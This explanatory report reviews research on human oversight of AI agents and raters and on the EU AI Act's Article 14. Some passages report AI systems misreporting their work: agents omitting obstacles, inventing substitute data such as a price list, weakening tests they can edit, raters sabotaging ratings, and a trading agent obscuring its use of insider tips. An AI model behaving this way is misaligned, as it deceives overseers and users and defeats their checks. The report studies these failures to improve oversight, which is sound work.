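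Knowing the subject of a task seems to matter more than knowing how to program. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved their aim and the record contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices in the subject had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28% to 33%. The gap between occupations was smaller. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows which rules a script must apply can direct an agent well without being able to write the script.

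Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and date, which rules out some other explanations. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. A user who writes precise instructions and confirms that the result is right may therefore look both more expert and more successful.

### Looking for errors in finished work

Supervising an agent that uses a web browser is much like supervising one that writes code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people supervising Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

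In the first, people could watch the browser, read a log of each action and look back through screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The log was so long and repetitive that people missed small errors that changed the answer.

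The second study tried three ways to summarise a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because the steps looked reasonable, which led several people to accept a wrong answer.

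For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, using the new display and the original one.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
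| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them. The two additional right judgements, a count derived from the paper's percentages and averages, came from no longer rejecting correct answers. People were also more confident when wrong. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

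The checklist repeated the agent's own account, so it could show a green tick for a requirement the agent had wrongly reported meeting. A real agent's summary would have the same fault. Participants also had a browser and several minutes for each answer, and many redid the task themselves, which someone using an agent to save time would rarely do.

The list of assumptions may be worth keeping even if it does not help people find more errors. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted to handle this differently. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only the family can correct such an assumption, and they can do so even if the agent is better at searching the web.

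### The argument that agents push people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires. An agent's user is also its overseer, and must follow a plan, a stream of actions and several sources of information while doing their own work. Constant requests for approval wear down the user's attention. Users also lose skill as they hand over more of the work, a problem Bainbridge had warned about.

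Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to how agents are trained. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success and use it to train the next model. If tired users approve whatever is smooth and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that hide difficulties. Poor supervision would then make later agents harder to supervise.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports the claim about attention, since the testers' refusals fell by more than two-thirds within a session. The claim about lost skill relies partly on self-reports and on studies of other kinds of work. The training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a potential mechanism. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some people find a better way to supervise instead of giving up.

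Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, which that rise might seem to support. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. They also answer the objection that better-designed AI will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems. They doubt that any agent could suit users with conflicting needs without sometimes failing.

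The paper's remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related changes for one review, and having people do some tasks unaided. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's work to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, much as the research firm did with its testers. These measures take time, some of which would go to inspections that software does better. The paper therefore recommends limits on what an agent may do without permission, and automatic checks for anything that does not need judgement. People could then save their attention for plans, which Anthropic's users were far more willing to object to.

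### Obstacles that agents leave out

Under the Basic Compact, an agent that cannot find a file should report this instead of quietly working around it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows that newer models are not necessarily better at this. In two tests, the models released in November failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They did, however, take fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks.

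OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacle, and that a developer can ask for this part of the compact in writing. Some omissions remained, and the instructions do not help people who use the same models in software that does not include them.

An agent should tell its supervisor when it can't find something it needs, and this matters more as the agent becomes more skilled. A weak agent that lacks a file usually produces something visibly broken, while a strong one can write a convincing substitute. For example, it might invent a price list that makes the rest of a shop's program run, and the owner may discover this only when customers pay the wrong amount. If the agent tells her "I could not find the price list", she can act on that without being a good programmer, whereas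 finding the substitution in the code might take an excellent one.

The amount of supervision an agent needs also depends on how well its work can be sorted into safe and doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer questions about patients' medical records and give their confidence in each answer. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

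### When the reasoning is no longer visible

Many models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and people or monitoring programs can read it for signs of trouble. This is the most direct form of observability, but it is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It adds that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

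Even a full written record would not have solved the problem in the Magentic-UI studies, where people took sensible-looking steps as a sign of a correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions. Supervisors will therefore have to rely more on evidence that does not depend on the model's own explanations, such as the files it changed, the commands it ran and the results of tests. These records show what the agent did, but they are a poor guide to what it will do next, and observability is meant to show both.

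### What programmers learn with AI help

The case for keeping people engaged depends on their learning and retaining enough to step in. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 mostly junior programmers who had to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz on what they had just done. Those with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The group with the assistant finished only slightly faster, and that difference could be due to chance.

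The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is also a skill a supervisor needs when an agent gets stuck. Among people who used the assistant, those who handed the coding over to it generally scored poorly, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. These groups were small, and the habit may not have caused the difference, since more curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more.

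The assistant answered questions in a chat window rather than doing the work as an agent does. An agent leaves its user even less to do, so the effect on learning could well be larger. The quiz also came right after a short task, so it cannot show what happens to a programmer over several years.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the person will have to do. The shop owner does not need to learn the library to test whether a discount counts twice. A software firm that expects its junior staff to rescue a failing system in five years has a stronger reason to make them write some code themselves. It should count the extra time as training, because the slower work will not usually improve the code they produce today.

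### Checking work without matching its maker

Bainbridge thought operators could not monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do. Some work avoids this problem because checking a result takes much less skill than producing it. For example, a person can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys.

Programmers use this principle when they write tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for the shop might place a £50 order with a 10% discount code and check that the total is £45. If the total is £40.50, the code has applied the discount twice. The test works equally well on a beginner's code and on code from an agent far better than the shop's own programmers.

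A good test also hardly ever fails correct code, while human overrides do much of their harm by rejecting it. The test can therefore improve the result even if it catches only a small share of errors, however good the agent becomes.

But a test checks only the cases its author thought of. The test with the £50 order doesn't cover a customer who also uses a gift card. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. An agent that can edit the tests may also weaken them so that they pass, so the person should keep some tests that the agent can't edit.

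Mathematical proof allows a much stronger check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the other. Under the conjecture, it is extremely hard, in a precise technical sense, to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from those in which hardly any can. This implies that, for many practical optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is just as hard.

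Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. Lean did not need to be able to invent that construction to check it. A reader can find out whether the proof is valid without judging the AI's reasoning, its confidence or its record on earlier problems, so the usual difficulties of filtering a better machine's answers do not arise.

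A person must still judge whether the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Suppose someone wanted a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but carelessly defined "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any even number is one plus an odd number. The proof would be valid but would have nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. To prevent this, someone has to read the definitions and the final statement. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and checking them takes knowledge of the subject more than brilliance.

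For ordinary software, this part of the job is harder because there is no agreed statement of what a shop should do. If the owner wants loyal customers to be able to combine two discounts, code that passes the £45 test could still be wrong for her. Agents can suggest tests and ask about such cases, but METR's staff did not find any of the models' own evaluation designs useful, so supervisors can't yet rely on agents to write good tests of what people want. And if the owner hasn't decided how discounts should combine, she can't use a test to check whether the agent got it right.

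## People judging whether AI behaviour is safe

No test can settle whether a chatbot's reply was honest or whether a household robot should have refused an order, so AI developers ask people to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people preferred. Other methods have an AI do the rating, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people still write the rules for these raters, help train them and check their work. If people approve answers that look good but are wrong, training will produce more of them.

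Scalable oversight is research on using AI to help people judge work they could not judge well on their own. An AI might look up evidence, split a long record into parts, or argue against another AI's answer. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

### Opportunity and risk

Sander Lanbo Shi, Miranda Anna Christ and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help in July and August 2026 and reported the results in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets in six subject areas. Some asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. Others asked whether a robot should carry out a household task, whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 raters online, who gave 35,613 judgements,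 three for each question without help and three with each kind of help. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the human answer.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

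The opportunity is the share of questions on which the human answer would correct the AI's, and the risk is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Choosing between these answers could achieve at most 78.0% accuracy, by taking the human answer on the 12.7% of questions where it would correct Sonnet's and Sonnet's answer on the rest. No such perfect chooser exists, since it would have to know who was right.

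People were particularly useful on the robot tasks. When the instructions named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. Overall, people were slightly less accurate than Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

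### Help that left more errors uncaught

In top-three assistance, Sonnet gave the rater its three most likely answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence, hoping people would weigh the alternatives. In subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Gemini then split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

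The table compares people's accuracy with and without help. "AI" means Sonnet for top-three assistance and Gemini for subtask delegation, each answering the questions separately. The figures for questions the AI got right can be calculated from the others.

| Questions | No help | Top three | No help | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| AI right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
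| AI wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With top-three assistance, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they did much worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 questions. People working alone got 127 of those right, and people with assistance got about 71. The assisted group made up for most of this loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right.

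Overall accuracy is the wrong measure of an overseer, because someone who copied all of Sonnet's answers would score 65.3%, better than the unaided raters, and would never catch an error. The share of errors caught isn't enough by itself either, because an overseer who objects to everything will catch many errors but also reject a lot of good work.

Signal detection theory, which Woods applied to this problem in 1985, combines the two. If a catch is a right human answer to a question the AI got wrong, and a false alarm is a wrong human answer to one it got right, people's sensitivity fell from about 0.38 to 0.16 with top-three assistance. With subtask delegation, it was 0.41 before and 0.45 after. So top-three assistance made people worse at telling Sonnet's good answers from its bad ones, while subtask delegation mainly made them less willing to contradict Gemini. Being less willing to contradict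 the AI means fewer false alarms but also fewer catches, which is harmful overall if approving an unsafe action is much worse than blocking a safe one. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with top-three assistance and to 84.9% with subtask delegation.

Offering alternatives did little to stop people from following the AI. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Subtask delegation often left people little to do. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work, like the users of Woods's computer consultant.

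In one deception question, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips. It told its manager about the tips, but said it had only considered them and had not acted on them directly. The reference answer was that the message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters agreed. Top-three assistance included that answer and an argument that the agent was trying to obscure its real reason for the trade. All three raters who saw this assistance called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters. Some readers may also find the message deceptive, and a few of the study's other reference answers are open to dispute.

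### Choosing between the answers automatically

Software could collect an answer from both the human and the AI and decide which to use, which would spare people from judging the AI. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for this. One took the more confident answer, another used the human's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence levels to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

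Despite that average, pairing Sonnet with unaided people gained about 0.9 points over Sonnet alone across all the questions the researchers had held back for testing. A perfect chooser would have gained about 12 points.

Confidence was too weak a guide to whether an answer was right. In a random pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three people was a weaker guide, at 64%. The AI also repeated many of its errors. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked, which kept one rule from using 39 human corrections. One rule always chose Gemini, so it used none of the 418 corrections that people could have made to Gemini's answers.

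### How far the results reach

The comparisons of assistance are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. Sonnet always provided the top-three answers and Gemini always provided the subtasks, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models answering alone could on two datasets. The lack of search may be one reason top-three assistance lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that required looking up facts.

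The near tie between people and AI is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect AI leaves little to correct. They dropped one set of questions about hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8%.

The gap between the AI and people was wider in an earlier experiment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The opportunity was 8.9%, which puts the risk at about 28%. The best rule for choosing between the AI's answer and a person's used the AI's for nearly every question and gained 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

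Here too, help worked mainly when the AI was right. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Splitting questions into subtasks did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model would produce subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later made their model state the purpose of the whole task first.

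The two experiments used different questions and models, so they do not show how quickly the opportunity shrinks. But it cannot exceed the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, even people who correct every error can add only one percentage point of accuracy.

### Evidence without a verdict

Relying on people only where the AI was least confident avoided the usual trade-off. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the most common human answer. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answer for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

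The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the AI was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and the passages it selected, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. With this help, people and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy.

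This suggests a more precise version of observability. People could see what the AI had found but not what it had concluded, so they had to draw their own conclusions. They benefited from the AI's searching even when its judgement wasn't useful.

In a later round, after the pool of raters had had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference. Unaided people did so much better that combining their answers with the AI's gave 90.3%. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Raters from earlier rounds could also take part in the experiment that reached 91.3%, so practice may explain some of that result.

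### Research after seeing the answer

Evidence may help people less if they already know the AI's answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied its effect on oversight in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

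GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for people with the list and 74% for people without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research was of some use.

The researchers suspect that people treated support for any part of GPT-4's argument as support for its conclusion. This could have happened on a Lojban question whose two options translated a sentence about crying at a funeral and differed only in the word for "cry". Someone who confirmed that GPT-4 had translated "at the funeral" correctly would have learned nothing about which option was right.

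Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were much more spread out. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held the best researchers back, but the result is a reason to let at least some overseers work without seeing its answer.

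In another experiment, 192 people questioned an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time, and their final answers were right 71% of the time. Half had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy, but the people who read them did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

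Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. On the factual questions, people who asked the AI more than one thing did worse. The people working with the AI may have succeeded mostly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, which works only while people know things the AI does not.

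### Debate between two AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers and a person or weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge can reach answers they could not have found alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, each speaking three times for up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

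| What people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Groups did no better after discussing a debate than before. Combining people's separate votes worked best, as it did for the hybrid confirmation tree.

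The adviser was also an unusually weak point of comparison, since a real adviser would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the debaters, got about 85% of the questions right before seeing any debate. Someone who trusted its answers would have been right more often than every group of human judges. Debate is meant for cases where such trust would be unwise, but the experiment did not include an AI whose ordinary answers were untrustworthy.

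AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, barely changed the accuracy of most of the other models, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to replace the human judge with a cheap model therefore has to test that particular model.

### One critic whose claims the judge can check

A critic can help a judge without being assigned a side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second AI said whether it agreed with each solution, and a weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first AI defended its answer with no critic.

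The researchers scored judges with equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Reducing wrong approvals matters in training because each one teaches a model to repeat its mistake, while rejecting a right solution only withholds a reward.

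Unlike the others, the successful pairings had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can then try that input, just as the shop owner could run a test. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

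Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. Programs and puzzles also have answers that software can check, unlike many questions about honesty or safety. Still, the successful critics pointed out specific faults and left the decision to someone else, which is roughly what Woods wanted from a machine adviser in 1985.

### What should change as the gap grows

A person who can no longer produce a better answer than the AI may still be able to check a quotation, try an input or notice a missing fact. Shi and colleagues suggest that, as models improve, assistance may have to supply evidence, tests and smaller questions. They also suggest asking people for their own judgements before showing them the AI's advice. Both approaches fit the experimental results better than giving people a finished argument and asking whether they agree.

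Organisations would also have to measure their overseers differently. Shi and colleagues could detect the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% because Sonnet made more than 1,300 errors on their questions. An AI that was wrong 1% of the time would make only about 40 errors, so a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. As the AI improves, organisations will depend more on planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code.

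Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate. An AI rater may have weaknesses that a person does not share, so a model in training would find it harder to exploit both. An AI rater might also sabotage its ratings, and institutions have far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. Finally, people are by definition the better judges of what people want.

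This last reason applies to the person whose wishes are at stake, but not necessarily to a rater hired to stand in for them. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters judged which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. They matched the user's choice on 46% of the held-out test questions, and Sonnet matched it on 53%. Neither did much better than chance, perhaps because they could not see the earlier conversation. Developers who want to know what users prefer would do better to ask the users.

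## The EU rule that people must oversee high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively. High-risk AI includes systems that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or recognise faces in a crowd. The article makes no exception for systems that are more accurate than their overseers.

### What overseers must be able to do

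The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppliers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each duty resembles at least one of the team-player principles, though the law does not mention them.

| What overseers must be able to do | Closest principle | Do they need to know when the machine is wrong? |
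|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Observability, common ground | Only for faults that tests and alarms miss |
| Stay aware of automation bias | An engaged human | Not to be aware of it, but yes to correct for it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Observability | No, since they can know what a score means without knowing whether it is right |
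| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Directability | Yes, if overriding is to improve results |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Directability | Not in each case, since a surge of complaints may be reason enough |

When the machine is more accurate than the person overseeing it, the duties on overriding and automation bias raise the most problems. Warning people about automation bias may lead them to reject more of the machine's output, both correct and incorrect, without making them better at telling which is which.

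Article 14 does not require a system to warn people when a case is beyond its abilities, so it has no counterpart to the Basic Compact. The article also does not apply directly to aircraft, where pilots must obey collision warnings even when they disagree with them.

Remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, has an additional rule that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right, and each checker independently confirms 90% of the right matches and 30% of the wrong ones. Both will confirm 729 right matches and nine wrong ones. The checks stop 91 wrong matches but discard 171 right ones, so they are worthwhile if acting on a wrong match is more than about twice as harmful as dropping a right one. That is plausible when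 a wrong match could lead to an arrest. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

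### Whether people can do it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. One of the two flaws he found is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output reduce automation bias but do not eliminate it.

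Some of the judges' overrides may not be mistakes, because a judge may have reasons for detention that the algorithm doesn't account for. The difference by race is much harder to defend. Green also cites a contrary case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The paper treats this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused.

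Green also objects that promising human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Officials usually want overrides because they doubt an algorithm's accuracy or because it leaves out something important. Green argues that in either case they should improve the algorithm or stop using it. If they add a reviewer instead, the fault remains and the public worries less about it.

A Wisconsin court case shows how this can happen. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as its scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to change one, the judge's discretion does not remove the concerns about its accuracy.

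Green's first objection is stronger when the machine is better than its reviewers, as Bainbridge argued about control rooms. Green even argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is too strong as a general rule, since a programmer can test code she could not have written, but it is more plausible for predictions about people, because nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will commit another crime.

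The second objection is weaker if the machine is accurate, but it still has some force. Reviewers who corrected every mistaken face match would not address the objection to police tracking everyone in a city, and they might even make the system harder to oppose.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an overseer can be blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Similarly, someone who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. Woods's double bind describes the overseer's position before anything goes wrong.

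One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

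The operators made the accident worse, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened. But they were relying on misleading instruments, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. The operators could control the plant (directability) but could not see what state it was in (observability), and they were blamed for intervening.

Something similar happened in Detroit after a mistaken facial recognition match led police to arrest the wrong man. According to Green, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

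The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. This may prevent the worst cases, but it does not by itself remove the double bind. The EU has no special rules on who pays for harm caused by AI. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with the difficulty of proving claims about AI.

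### Reasons for human authority other than accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Someone has to answer for decisions, people need a way to contest them, and someone needs the power to withdraw a harmful system. None of these requires a person who makes better individual decisions than the machine.

The head of a benefits office, for example, can answer for choosing a system, setting its goals and checking its record without being able to judge claims better than it does. Green's proposal would place more responsibility on the people who decide to use a system and less on the nearest operator. An agency would have to publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure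 that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

When someone contests a decision, the appeals officer may have information about the case that the system lacked. If a claimant brings a payslip that was missing from the original file, the officer only has to understand why it matters, and doesn't need to be better than the system at deciding claims from the original file.

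However, adding a person to the original decision can weaken the right to contest it. Some protections in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that people may lose these protections when an organisation adds a human to the process, even if that human's role is unclear. Green also points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom will not know how to use that right.

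The power to withdraw a system depends even less on individual judgement. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, can investigate some systems after a complaint and order their withdrawal. These include a hiring tool whose maker also developed the underlying AI model. Investigators can examine thousands of decisions together and find a pattern that no reviewer would notice in a single file.

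These are good reasons to keep people in authority, but not to have someone approve every decision. An official who doesn't review undisputed cases can still answer for a system, hear appeals and shut it down.

### Attempts to define effective oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight without saying how effective it must be. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving complementarity.

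They also say that overseers need access to the right information and must notice it and interpret it correctly. Overseers also need the authority and skill to intervene, and a way to do so that works in the time available. Better interfaces and clearer job descriptions can supply much of this. When the machine is more competent, the hardest part is interpreting the information, because an unusual answer may be a mistake or may reflect something the overseer has missed.

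Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other. The template is useful for finding badly designed roles before they cause trouble. But they tested only whether it was practical, not whether it reduced harm, so it has not yet met their standard for effectiveness.

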